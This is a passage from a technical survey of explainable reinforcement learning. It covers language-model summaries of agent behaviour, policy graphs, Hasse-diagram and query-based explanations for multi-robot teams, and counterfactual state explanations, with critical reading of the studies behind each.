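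Language models can summarize an agent's behaviour without using its Q-values. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) turn an agent's logs into sentences describing, for example, a locked door ahead and a key to the left, then ask a language model to describe the agent's goals and habits from them. The model writes several summaries, and the program picks one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred these texts to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and participants identified the policy being summarized at least as well from the texts as from the clips.

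The method needs only observations, actions and rewards, from 50 episodes per agent in the simpler environments. However, those environments were gridworlds, where a few rules can describe everything the agent sees in words. For a robot with a camera, another program would have to describe the images, and its mistakes would end up in the summary. Admoni and colleagues warn that a language model used carelessly can produce a plausible description that doesn't match the policy.

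### Maps of a policy

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) represents the whole policy as a graph, whereas clips show examples from which the viewer must infer the pattern. Each node in the graph is an abstract state, a group of states that the agent treats in much the same way. Each arrow is labeled with the probability that the agent's next step takes it from one group to the other.

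Their program starts from a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the next state. These can come from training, when the agent still behaved differently, so the program first throws out every transition in which the current policy would have acted otherwise. It sorts the rest by action. Within each group, it then checks how strongly each yes-or-no feature of the state affects the expected return:

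I_f = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average returns expected from states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of those states in the group.

For example, a group might contain 100 states in which robot 3 moves forward. In half of them the door ahead is open and the expected return is 8, and in the other half it is closed and the expected return is 4. Ignoring the sign, the door's score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The battery is full in 80 of the states, where the expected return averages 6.2, and low in 20, where it averages 5.2, so the battery's score is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the threshold is 1, the program splits the group by the door but not by the battery. It keeps splitting until no feature's score exceeds the threshold in any group. Then it counts transitions between groups. If 30 of the 40 transitions from one group lead to a second group, the arrow from the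 first to the second gets a probability of 0.75.

The grouping would work just as well in supervised learning, where a bank could split loan applicants by the features that most affect their predicted risk. The arrows have no counterpart there because one applicant doesn't lead to another. The arrows let a person follow the agent several steps ahead and check, for example, whether it can get caught in a loop.

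Topin and Veloso tested the graphs on an invented factory task in which the agent makes items out of other items. With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. Given transitions from only a tenth of the non-terminal states, the program's judgments of whether a feature was important in a state were correct in over 93% of cases. In tests with up to about a billion states, the graphs grew far more slowly than the number of states. Where the outcomes of actions were partly random, predictions got steadily worse the further ahead they were made, because the arrows treat all states in a group as interchangeable. The method also assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same state, and that someone has described the states by yes-or-no features.

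McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *CAPS* that people can't read anything from such a graph except its shape, because its nodes have no names. They ask the user for simple statements about the environment, such as "the car is moving fast", and label each node with the statements that apply to it. They also let the user choose the size of the graph. A clustering program arranges the states in a tree, and cutting the tree higher up gives fewer, broader groups. By default, the program chooses the height that minimizes the sum of three numbers: the error in the values that the graph implies, the average uncertainty about which action the agent takes in a group, and a penalty for each additional node.

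CAPS also works for policies that choose actions partly at random, and it marks a group of states as critical when the policy strongly favours one action there. In a user study, people who saw its graphs correctly identified the agent's state and next action 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. Some of this gap probably comes from the labels, because Topin and Veloso's method, one of the two earlier methods tested, does not label its nodes.

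Topin and Veloso's method needs the policy, an estimate of the return from each state and many transitions. CAPS works with 500 steps or fewer, each with the state, the action, the estimated return, the policy's uncertainty and the next state. These are easy to collect, but 500 steps may cover only one mission for a robot, and the graph can't include situations that didn't occur in them. For robots that see only part of their surroundings, someone also has to add features for what the robot remembers. Otherwise the graph uses the same node for a room before and after the search.

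### One controller, several robots

A centralized team has a single joint policy, so the same approach works if each node describes all the agents at once. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built such a graph for a drone and two ground vehicles on a rescue mission. The drone needs a ground vehicle's help to rescue the victim, the two ground vehicles must work together to move an obstacle, and any of the three can fight the fire behind it.

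A user first lists the features that matter, which here are whether an agent has detected each of the three tasks and whether it has completed each one. These six yes-or-no features allow 262,144 combinations across three agents, but only 63 came up when the researchers ran the trained team. They counted how often each joint action led from one combination to another and got a graph with 577 transitions.

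577 transitions are too many for a reader to take in, so the program looks for the most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. A path's probability is the product of its transitions' probabilities. Route-finding programs look for the smallest sum of distances, so Boggess and colleagues give each transition with probability p the length −log p, which makes the most probable path the shortest. For example, a two-step path with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a length of 0.33, which is shorter than a direct step with probability 0.6, whose length is 0.51.

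The best path in the rescue example has eight states. The program notes which agents complete which task at each step and leaves out the steps where no agent completes a task. It puts the rest in a small chart with a row for each agent. The chart shows one ground vehicle and the drone rescuing the victim, then both ground vehicles moving the obstacle, and then the drone fighting the fire. The method also handled 19 warehouse robots, and every summary took less than a second.

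In a study with 116 people, the researchers compared the chart with an animation of the same path. Participants answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. They rated the chart higher for completeness, but not significantly higher on the other six scales. Both displays showed the same sequence of events, so the study supports the chart as a format but didn't test whether the most probable path is the right thing to show.

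A chart of the most probable path may not show what the team usually does. A path with seven transitions, each with probability 0.8, occurs in only 21% of runs, so the operator should see that figure next to the chart. The path may also show tasks in a less common order. Suppose one path with the order A, B has a probability of 0.2, and four slightly different paths with the order B, A have 0.15 each. The chart shows A before B, although the team does B first three times as often.

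To build this graph, an explainer needs every agent's state and action at every step, in one record with a common clock. A central controller already has this record, but when the agents act separately, someone has to assemble it afterwards. The method also assumes that agents completing a task together do so at the same step and that each gets part of the reward.

### Why a graph for each robot is not enough

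It is tempting to skip that work and draw a separate graph for each robot. The trouble is that what each robot does most often need not add up to anything the team does. Suppose the three rescue robots are now flexible about who does what. Robots 1 and 2 still lift the beam together (C), but either can put out the fire (B), and robot 2 sometimes takes over the search of the other wing (D). Here is what they did in 100 missions:

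| Missions | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C | C | D |
| 30 | A, C | B, C | D |
| 30 | A, C | B, C, D | nothing |
| Most frequent for each robot | A, C (60 missions) | C (40 missions) | D (70 missions) |

One of the robots put out the fire in each of the 100 missions, so the combination in the bottom row, where nobody puts it out, never occurred. An operator who relied on that row might send firefighters into the building for no reason. More missions wouldn't help, because each robot's figures are already correct. The problem is that the separate graphs don't show which of the robots' choices go together.

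Boggess and colleagues compared their method for decentralized teams with a display of this kind, which places the agents' graphs side by side and highlights the most likely sequence in each. They warn that this may mislead users, who also have to compare the graphs themselves to see which agents worked together.

### Building a Hasse diagram from separate logs

Their own method keeps the robots' logs from one episode together. Saulières mentions an earlier kind of summary for single agents, which lists landmarks (milestones that the agent tries to reach) and leaves the order of some of them open. Such a partial order is a choice about how much to show when there is only one agent, but it is unavoidable for robots without a common clock. A Hasse diagram is the standard way to draw a partial order.

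The program takes each robot's list of completed tasks. In the original rescue example, robot 1's list is A, C, robot 2's is B, C, and robot 3's is just D. The diagram starts with a single empty node. The program then goes through the lists one robot at a time and one task at a time, and applies two rules:

- If no node for the task exists yet, create one and write the robot's name on it. If there is one already, add the robot's name to it.
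- Draw an arrow to this node from the node of the robot's previous task, unless that arrow is already there. If this is the robot's first task, draw the arrow from the start.

The example takes five steps:

| Log entry | Node | New arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 does A | New node A (robot 1) | Start → A |
| Robot 1 does C | New node C (robot 1) | A → C |
| Robot 2 does B | New node B (robot 2) | Start → B |
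| Robot 2 does C | Robot 2 joins node C | B → C |
| Robot 3 does D | New node D (robot 3) | Start → D |

Finally, the program removes redundant arrows. An arrow from one node to another is redundant if a longer path also leads from the first to the second. None of the five arrows above is redundant. But if a fourth robot had only helped with the beam, its list would be just C, which would add an arrow from the start to C. The program would delete that arrow because the path through A already shows that C came after the start.

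In the finished diagram, C is labeled with both robots 1 and 2 because they did it together. If the logs don't establish the order of two tasks, no path connects them, so A and B lead to C separately, and D is on its own branch from the start.

Boggess and colleagues prove that these diagrams are always correct and complete. A diagram is correct if no path through it contradicts the order of tasks in any robot's log. It is complete if, for every robot, some path contains every task on its list. The path from the start through A to C contains all of robot 1's list. It includes only C from robot 2's list, which is allowed because a single task can't be in the wrong order. The path through B to C contains robot 2's whole list, and the branch to D contains robot 3's. Removing redundant arrows keeps the diagram complete because the program deletes an arrow only where another path connects the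 same two nodes.

These guarantees apply only to the logs that the program received. If robot 2's log is lost in the fire, the diagram shows A, then C by robot 1 alone, and D. It is still correct and complete for the two remaining logs, but it doesn't show that a second robot helped lift the beam or that there was a fire.

An arrow from A to C also shows only that A came before C in this episode. The robots may need a clear doorway to reach the beam, or robot 1 may just have happened to pass the doorway on its way. The explainer needs diagrams from many episodes to tell which is true, and the same researchers use collections of them to answer questions about when a team does something.

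The method assumes that the logs show which tasks were completed and that robots sharing a task finish it at the same moment. The program recognizes a shared task only by its name, so if robot 1 searches a room in the morning and robot 3 searches it again in the afternoon, the diagram shows them searching together. If robot 1 searches the kitchen and then the hall, and robot 3 searches the hall and then the kitchen, the arrows form a cycle and the diagram cannot put the tasks in order. Tasks that can happen more than once therefore need a separate name for each occasion.

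Where the assumptions hold, the method needs only a list of each robot's tasks in order, with no times, observations, Q-values or access to the networks. A robot could send such a list over a poor radio link. The method works regardless of how the robots learned their policies, and a user who cares about only some of the robots or tasks can leave out the rest.

### How small the diagrams really are

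Boggess and colleagues compared the size of their diagrams with that of the side-by-side graphs in four gridworlds. These are the largest settings, with agents that trained together and act separately:

| Setting | Agents | Tasks | Nodes in a Hasse diagram | Nodes in the side-by-side graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 |
| Collecting food | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 |
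| Doors with pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 |

A Hasse diagram covers one episode, while the graphs cover all the sequences from 100 episodes, so the two columns are not directly comparable. One hundred diagrams of 8 nodes each would have 800 nodes, more than the 534 in the graphs. Each figure in the Hasse column is just the number of tasks plus one for the start.

A more important question is whether a few diagrams can represent the rest. For an operator who wants to know what the team will probably do next time, Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many episodes and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. In the search and rescue setting, however, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so none was more frequent than the others. The researchers point out that the number of arrows per diagram took only six different values, so the diagrams fell into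 a few structural types. This is a weak form of similarity, because if robots 1 and 2 swap the doorway and the fire, the number of arrows stays the same but the operator has to send help to a different robot.

The diagrams add little in the warehouse. They had 19 arrows for 19 tasks, so every task had exactly one immediate predecessor. This happens when four robots each work through their own list, and four plain lists would give the operator the same information.

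In a user study, 20 people with an average age of 22 answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and which tasks had to come first. On average, they got 4.25 of 6 questions right with the new method and 3.1 with the side-by-side graphs. The difference was statistically significant, and they took about as long with either.

Instead of the Hasse diagrams themselves, participants saw a table of robots and tasks and a written list of ordering rules, both derived from the diagrams, for each of the three most frequent plans in 100 episodes. Each plan's likelihood appeared underneath. The participants with the better scores therefore had both different information and an easier format, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. The format also depends on plans recurring, which they didn't in the largest rescue setting. As with the chart for centralized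 teams, people rated the new summaries higher for completeness but not significantly higher on the other six scales. Boggess and colleagues think participants may have been used to flowcharts, which the side-by-side graphs resemble.

### Summaries that a team can carry out

A Hasse diagram shows which tasks the robots completed but not how they moved. For a team whose skill lies in moving together, such as three robots balancing a ball on a platform, the diagram would omit nearly everything. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the team's joint movements.

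One method records 1,000 episodes of a trained team and stores every joint action, with its time step, in a type of neural network that merges similar entries and keeps the results in readable form. It then merges similar episodes in the same way. For a team of balancing robots, this reduced almost 100,000 joint actions to 3,883 patterns and the 1,000 episodes to 59.

To write out one of these episode patterns, the program cuts it into short intervals and averages the actions in each. It drops any action that fewer than two agents share and merges neighbouring intervals with the same content. One result describes four tanks in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. They move west away from the enemy, spread out north and south, move west again, advance east, and then concentrate their fire on enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn.

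This is detailed enough to serve as orders, so Wai and colleagues had the tanks follow it instead of their policy. Over ten runs of 1,000 games, the tanks won 93.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% under the original policy. (The paper calls this 93% of the original performance, but 93.2 is over 99% of 93.7.) The researchers then altered the orders to see which parts mattered. The tanks won 88.1% of games when they spread out west and north instead of south and north, 69.9% after a further change at step 8, and 19.8% when they didn't spread out at all.

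Few other summaries have passed a test like this, in which a team loses if the orders it follows are wrong. Asking people to judge a description is a weaker test, because they can find it convincing even when it is wrong. The result also shows that the early manoeuvre, which a viewer might easily have taken for aimless driving, was essential. In a separate study, 31 people watched videos of the tanks with and without the explanations. They gave the explanations median ratings between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5, though they had no other kind of explanation to compare them with.

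The test shows less about how the policy works. The orders follow a fixed schedule, with the tanks doing one thing in steps 4 to 6 and another in steps 7 to 9 whatever the enemy does, while the policy responds to what each tank observes. The orders still win nearly as often, which suggests that the tanks' situation hardly varies from game to game, and Wai and colleagues list this scenario as having little randomness. The paper reports no such test for the balancing task, where objects start in random places. Orders from one burning building would be of little use in the next, where the doorway is somewhere else. Wai and colleagues propose adding state information in future work.

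MEASE is a black-box method that needs every agent's action at every step, recorded on a common clock, and the outcome of each episode, but not the policy, Q-values or observations. A simulator can supply 1,000 such records, but a rescue service would need years to collect them. The rule that at least two agents must share an action suits tanks that fight side by side better than robots with separate jobs. Robot 3, which searches the other wing alone, would appear in the summary only when it happened to make the same move as another robot.

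## Answering questions about when, why not and what next

A summary shows what its designer chose to show, but an operator often has a specific question, such as when robots 1 and 2 lift the beam. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presented algorithms that answer such questions about a single robot. The algorithms work with both hand-written control code and learned policies, and are meant to help non-experts find faults. Boggess and colleagues have since adapted the approach to centralized teams, to questions about whole plans, and to teams whose members act separately.

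### From a table of states to a sentence

A person first chooses yes-or-no features that describe a state. The program marks the recorded states in which the robot did what the user is asking about. It then looks for the shortest Boolean formula (features joined by "and", "or" and "not") that is true of the marked states and false of the others. A template turns the formula into a sentence.

Suppose the operator asks when robot 3 turns round, and the log contains every combination of three features:

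| Stairs ahead | Battery low | Smoke | Robot 3 turns round |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |

Copying out the five "yes" rows would give a sentence with five clauses. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to simplify Boolean formulas, shortens it by merging "yes" rows that differ in only one feature. The fifth and sixth rows differ only in smoke, so they merge into "stairs ahead and battery not low". The last two rows merge into "stairs ahead and battery low". These two results differ only in the battery, so they merge into "stairs ahead". The fourth and eighth rows merge into "battery low and smoke". No other merge is useful, so the answer is that robot 3 turns round when there are stairs ahead, or when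 its battery is low and there is smoke.

This much would work equally well for a classifier. The explainer needs only the features and the action at each step, not Q-values or access to the network.

Real logs seldom contain every combination, though. Suppose robot 3 has only encountered smoke when its battery was low, so the second and sixth rows are missing. Engineers who simplify circuits with the algorithm usually count a missing row as "yes" or "no", whichever makes the formula shorter. Here the result is "stairs ahead or smoke", which leaves out the battery. An operator who relies on this formula might send a fully charged robot 3 into a smoky corridor expecting it to turn round, but it would drive on.

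### Questions to a centralized team

For a team with one controller, a row has to describe all the robots at once. Boggess and colleagues tried this in 2022 on the drone and two ground vehicles whose joint policy they also summarized. They asked when the drone rescues the victim. According to the plain version of the method, the drone does this when it detects the victim and the first ground vehicle either doesn't detect the fire or doesn't detect the obstacle. The formula fits the recorded states, but the fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, and the answer leaves out that the drone needs a ground vehicle's help.

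Their solution is a relevance filter. Before the program simplifies anything, someone lists which robots, features and combinations of actions matter for each task. For the rescue, the list contains all three robots, two features (whether a robot has detected the victim and whether it has completed the rescue) and the two possible pairs of drone and ground vehicle. With the filter, the answer becomes that the drone rescues the victim when it and either ground vehicle detect the victim.

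The filter also makes the calculation feasible. In the worst case, the work grows roughly as 3ⁿ/ln n, where n is the number of yes-or-no features across all the robots. Three robots with six features each have n = 18, and the formula gives about 134 million. The filter leaves two features per robot, so n = 6 and the formula gives about 400. These are some of the times that Boggess and colleagues measured for "when" questions on a laptop:

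| Team | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 3 agents | 0.07 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Search and rescue, 5 agents | more than an hour | 0.07 seconds |
| Warehouse, 4 agents | 3.3 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Warehouse, 19 agents | more than an hour | 3.9 seconds |

In a study with 116 people, participants answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones, and they rated the filtered answers higher on all seven scales. This shows that people do better with short answers that mention cooperation. It is weaker evidence that the method discovers cooperation, because whoever wrote the filter had already specified that a rescue takes a drone and a ground vehicle.

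The filter can hide faults from a developer looking for them. If a flaw in training makes the drone abandon a rescue whenever it sees flames, the developer needs to know about the fire, but the filter has removed that feature.

This version answers "what" questions without a formula. The program collects the actions that a robot took under the given conditions, discards the irrelevant ones and reports the most frequent of the rest. Because it discards irrelevant actions before it picks the most frequent, it can report an action that the robot rarely takes. For example, if the drone waits in 70% of the states where it detects the victim, moves in 20% and starts a rescue in 10%, and only rescuing counts as relevant, the program will answer that the drone most likely starts a rescue.

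All of these answers require the same joint record as the team's summary chart.

### Why the team doesn't follow another plan

An operator may have a whole plan in mind and wonder why the team does something else. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) addresses this question for centralized teams. The user lists tasks in order and names the robots for each. In the paper's example, robots I and II remove an obstacle, then robot I rescues a victim, then robots II and III fight a fire. Tasks the user leaves out may happen at any point.

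The program writes the plan as a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

P>0 [ ◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ ◇τ₃)) ]

Each τ stands for a task with its robots, ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and P>0 means that the probability is greater than zero. The formula therefore means that the team has some chance of doing τ₁, later τ₂, and later τ₃.

A model checker, which searches a model exhaustively, then looks for such a sequence in a graph of sampled runs. This graph is like the one behind the 2022 chart, but its nodes record only which robots have completed which tasks. If no path fits, there may just have been too few runs, so the program simulates more, starting from states that match as much of the plan as possible and have come up least often. In the experiments, it added ten simulations of up to 50 steps each.

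If there is still no match, the program explains the first task that fails, repairs the plan with as few changes as it can, and checks again:

1. The obstacle comes first in the plan. In the graph, robots II and III had fought the fire before anyone removed the obstacle. The explanation is that the fire has to come first, and the program moves it to the front.
2. The new plan has robot I rescuing the victim alone, but in the graph robot III helped. The explanation is that robot I needs robot III, and the program adds it.
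3. The plan now fits a path, so the program stops.

Boggess and colleagues tested this on four gridworlds with up to nine agents. Feasible plans took 0.8 to 24.4 seconds to check. Infeasible plans took 2.2 to 126.8 seconds, including the explanations, and the longest of these times may be too slow for an operator with a minute to decide.

Calling a plan "infeasible" means only that no one has observed the team completing it. If the team completes a plan in 5% of runs from the chosen starting points, there is about a 60% chance that it won't do so in any of ten simulations. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that a plan is infeasible only "with high probability", and only if there are enough simulations.

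Their proof that a "feasible" answer is always right has a gap. Every step on a matching path occurred in some run, but the steps may come from different runs. Suppose that when the rescue team clears the doorway (A) before putting out the fire (B), smoke fills the corridor and nobody can lift the beam (C). When the team does B before A, it goes on to C. Both orders lead to the same node, "A and B complete", so the graph contains the path A, B, C, which the team never follows.

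In a study with 88 people, participants saw why one plan was infeasible and then judged another. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with this method and 0.6 with a method adapted from single agents. The older method explains only the first failure, and the example question that Boggess and colleagues give can't be answered without knowing the second. Much of the difference therefore comes from information missing from the older explanations. Participants did not rate those explanations as significantly less complete, perhaps because they didn't know how many failures there were.

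The method needs the joint policy and a simulator that can start from a stored state. With these, a developer could also train an agent to do what the user had in mind. In *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières (2026) let the user state a preference in temporal logic, then train a range of policies that balance it against the agent's original behaviour. Comparing these policies can show the drawbacks of following the preference, such as a mission that takes ten minutes longer. A feasibility check can't show this, but it requires no training.

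### "Must" and "may" when the robots have separate logs

A team without a common clock has no joint record to turn into rows, so Boggess and colleagues start from the Hasse diagrams of many episodes. In these diagrams, a path connects two tasks only if their order can be determined from the logs.

To answer the question "When do robots 1 and 2 do C?", the program finds C in each diagram and checks which other tasks have a path to or from it. In the rescue example, A and B both lead to C. Robot 3 searched the other wing (D) alone, so no path connects D with C, and the program enters D in what Boggess and colleagues call an uncertainty dictionary for that episode. It then turns the nodes of the diagram into rows of a truth table. The program counts an uncertain feature as true so that it doesn't overlook a possible requirement.

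| Node | A complete | B complete | D complete | Robots 1 and 2 do C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | no | yes (uncertain) | no |
| A | yes | no | yes (uncertain) | no |
| B | no | yes | yes (uncertain) | no |
| D | no | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes (uncertain) | yes |

The program simplifies the table with Quine-McCluskey, and the template writes "must" for the certain features that remain and "may" for the uncertain ones. The operator would read that A and B must be complete before robots 1 and 2 do C, and that D may need to be. (The published version also has a feature for each robot's part in C, so its answers state who has to take part.)

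Whether D stays in the simplified formula depends again on the missing rows, which here are the four combinations without D. If they count as "no", the formula is "A and B and D", and the operator gets the answer above. If they can count as either "yes" or "no", "A and B" is enough to single out C, and the "may" disappears from the answer. That is an improvement if D is irrelevant, but if robots 1 and 2 were actually waiting for a radio message that robot 3 sends after its search, the answer omits a true precondition. Boggess and colleagues' sample answer keeps a task of unknown order, which fits counting missing rows as "no". However, with only one marked row, that treatment doesn't shorten the formula, so the answer would also include any irrelevant feature in the table.

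A different kind of mission can settle the matter. Suppose robot 2 once lifted the beam and then searched the other wing itself. Its own log records C before D, so this mission adds a marked row with "no" under D. That row merges with the old one, which justifies dropping D. More missions of the original kind wouldn't help, because robot 3 would be alone in the other wing every time and the order would stay unknown.

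To answer "Why don't robots 1 and 2 do C when only A is complete?", the program reverses the comparison. It marks the situation in the question, where A is complete and B and D are not, and compares it with the situations in which the robots did C. In those situations, A and B were complete and D counts as complete. The full answer is that B must be completed and D may need to be.

But one difference is enough to tell these two rows apart, so if missing rows can count either way, "B is not complete" and "D is not complete" are equally short formulas. If the algorithm returns the second, the operator learns only that the other wing may need searching, and nothing about the fire, which is the one thing known to come first. Listing every difference between the two rows would avoid this but make the answers longer.

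The question "What do the robots do after C?" again requires no formula. The program lists the tasks that come directly after C in any diagram as certain, and tasks with no known order relative to C as possible. In the rescue example nothing comes after C, so the answer is that the robots may do D.

The word "certain" is misleading here. In the more flexible team described earlier, robot 2 did D straight after C in 30 of 100 missions, and in the other 70 the order was unknown. The program collects tasks from all the diagrams, so it lists D as both certain and possible. D would be listed as certain even if it came straight after C in only one mission, because this version doesn't count frequencies as the 2022 method did. The published results suggest that such overlaps occur. In a warehouse with 19 tasks, the answer to a "what" question contained 9 certain and 11 possible tasks, which adds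 up to one more than the total number of tasks.

For all three questions, the explainer needs only the task lists behind the Hasse diagrams, from many episodes, and somebody's choice of relevant features.

### The warehouse and the study

Boggess and colleagues compared their answers with a baseline. They applied Hayes and Shah's method to each agent separately and merged the results, which contain no "may" because the baseline ignores unknown orders. The table gives the number of features in the answers to "when" questions, for agents that trained together and act separately:

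| Setting | Certain features | Uncertain features | Features in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 9 agents, 7 tasks | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Collecting food, 9 agents, 9 tasks | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse, 4 agents, 19 tasks | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Doors with pressure plates, 7 agents, 6 tasks | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The method failed in the warehouse, where all 153 features were uncertain, so the answer to the operator's question would be a list of 153 things that may have to happen first. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to how asynchronously the robots work. Size alone doesn't explain it, because a smaller warehouse with three separately trained agents and four tasks also produced no certain features, though it produced only two uncertain ones. The method does at least label these features as uncertain, whereas the baseline presented 267 features as certain.

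Every answer took less than a second, but the worst case is still exponential. The same formula as before gives about 26,000 for 10 relevant features and about 1.2 billion for 20. An explainer for a large team therefore depends on someone choosing the relevant features well.

Boggess and colleagues tested whether people could use the answers by showing 21 participants a rescue scenario with four agents and four tasks. Each participant answered two questions of each type using the new method and two using the baseline. Participants answered more questions correctly with the new method for all three types, with effect sizes of 2.16 for "when", 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what". These effect sizes measure the average improvement relative to how much the improvement varied between people, and anything above 0.8 usually counts as large. Participants also rated the new answers higher on all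 seven scales and took no longer to respond.

These effects are so large partly because of the questions. In one, participants had to select every task that could occur after robot 2 had checked the stairs. The new explanation listed two tasks that would come next and one that might. The baseline listed only tasks that were certain to come next, so a careful reader of it would have had no reason to select the third. The study is good evidence that people understand "may" and use it correctly, but it included only four tasks, so it didn't test whether they could handle anything like the warehouse's 153.

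### Causes or regularities

Suppose the program finds that B must be complete before robots 1 and 2 do C. The logs would look the same in at least three cases. If the heat makes it impossible to reach the beam, the operator should send firefighters. If the robots can lift the beam but have learned to wait, because the fire was always out by then in training, she should override them. If robot 2 just passes the fire on its way to the beam, she needn't do anything.

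The query methods cannot distinguish these cases because they contain no causal model of why an agent acts. They find what the recorded successes had in common, which can be accidental, as with the drone's supposed dependence on a ground vehicle not seeing the fire. "Must" therefore means "always did, in these runs". "Cannot" is limited in the same way when a plan is explained as infeasible because the robots cannot remove the obstacle before fighting the fire. The samples came from the trained policy, so they don't show what the robots could do under a different one.

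A regularity is often enough to predict the next mission under similar conditions, but not when the operator wants to change something, such as having firefighters deal with the fire so that robot 2 can go straight to the beam. A developer with all the policies and a simulator could test the effect of such a change by moving the fire away from robot 2's route before a simulated mission starts, and leaving it burning. If the robots still lift the beam, robot 2 had only been passing the fire on its way. If they don't, the developer can override the policies and command the lift. A successful lift would mean that the robots had been waiting only because of their policies, while a failed one would suggest a physical obstacle.

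## Counterfactual explanations for a single agent

Moving the fire and rerunning the mission shows what the agent would decide in a changed situation. A counterfactual explanation instead starts with a decision the agent did not make and identifies the closest situation in which it would have made it.

Counterfactual explanations come from supervised learning, where the standard example is a loan application. A bank's model rejects the application, and the applicant wants to know what would have to be different for the model to approve it.

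### The nearest application that succeeds

Gajcin and Dusparic describe an early method by Wachter and colleagues, who look for the changed input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

L = λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term penalizes outputs that differ from y′, the second penalizes large changes to the input, and the weight λ sets the balance between them.

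Suppose an applicant earns £28,000 a year and owes £6,000. The model's score is income minus twice the debt, in thousands of pounds, so the applicant scores 16, and the bank approves scores of 20 or more. Paying off £2,000 or earning £4,000 more would be enough for approval, but if d is straight-line distance, the nearest successful application has £800 more income and £1,600 less debt. Minimising the formula can also produce an application that would still be rejected. With λ = 1 and a target of 20, the sum is lowest at a score of 19.8. A larger λ brings the score closer to 20.

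Researchers therefore judge a counterfactual by several properties:

- Validity: the model really does give the desired output.
- Proximity: the changed input is close to the original.
- Sparsity: few features change. Paying off £2,000 is sparser than the mixed change, although it is slightly further away.
- Actionability: the person can make the change, which rules out becoming ten years younger.
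- Plausibility: the changed input looks like a real one.
- Causal consistency: the changes fit together. Gajcin and Dusparic repeat an example in which the applicant gains a Master's degree without getting any older.

The formula covers only validity and proximity. Later methods add terms for the other properties, or search only among inputs that resemble the training data.

### Redrawing the screen

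For an agent, the state takes the place of the application and the action takes the place of the bank's decision. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, did this for agents that play Atari games from the screen. An existing method that changes individual pixels gave them either the same picture again or one full of speckles, so they trained neural networks to redraw the whole screen:

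1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. Its training removes any information that would reveal which action the agent prefers.
2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities, because the numbers no longer contain that information.
3. To explain why the agent didn't move right, the program takes the agent's internal representation of the screen and shifts it as little as possible until "move right" becomes the most likely action.
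4. The generator redraws the screen using the new action probabilities.

In one generated *Space Invaders* screen, an enemy was missing, and the agent would move right instead of moving left and shooting. Some generated screens did not make sense. One from the submarine game *Seaquest* showed two submarines, although the training screens never contained more than one.

Olson and colleagues tested the method with an agent that couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well as a normal one. Thirty people watched videos of both agents, and 57% picked out the flawed one. After studying 20 explanations, 90% picked it out and 60% could name the flaw, which none of them could do before seeing the explanations. Another 30 people saw real frames instead of generated ones. Each was the most similar frame, out of 25 million recorded, in which the agent acted differently. The share of this group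 who picked out the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance. Even the closest match often differed from the original frame in many irrelevant ways.

However, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) point out in *GANterfactual-RL* that the flaw suited the method, because the generated screens for the flawed agent never moved the ship and people only had to notice which object stayed still. They add that the training does not directly ensure that the agent would take the new action on the redrawn screen. This is also awkward to check, because the agent reads the last four frames and the generator draws only one.

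Huber and colleagues treat the task as translating images between groups, where each group contains the screens on which the agent chose a particular action. A generator learns to turn a "left" screen into a "right" screen, much as image programs turn horses into zebras without changing the background. Training penalizes images that don't look like the game, images that a second network wouldn't assign to the desired action, and changes that the generator can't reverse. This method needs only recorded screens and the agent's action on each, whereas Olson and colleagues' method needs access to the inside of the agent's network.

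In one example from *Pacman*, the agent doesn't take the shortest way to a pill, either because it is avoiding a ghost or because it hasn't recognized the shortcut. In the counterfactual, a redrawn version of the screen, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortcut, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

For their user study, Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents with different rewards, including one rewarded only for eating power pills and another only for staying alive. The explanations helped participants work out what each agent was trying to do, but not choose the right agent for a task. Participants also weren't more satisfied with the explanations.

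### One square away and eleven steps apart

These methods measure how close two states are by how similar they look. Gajcin and Dusparic asked in what position a certain move would be best for a chess program. A method from supervised learning returned a board that was very similar to the current one but could not be reached from it by legal moves.

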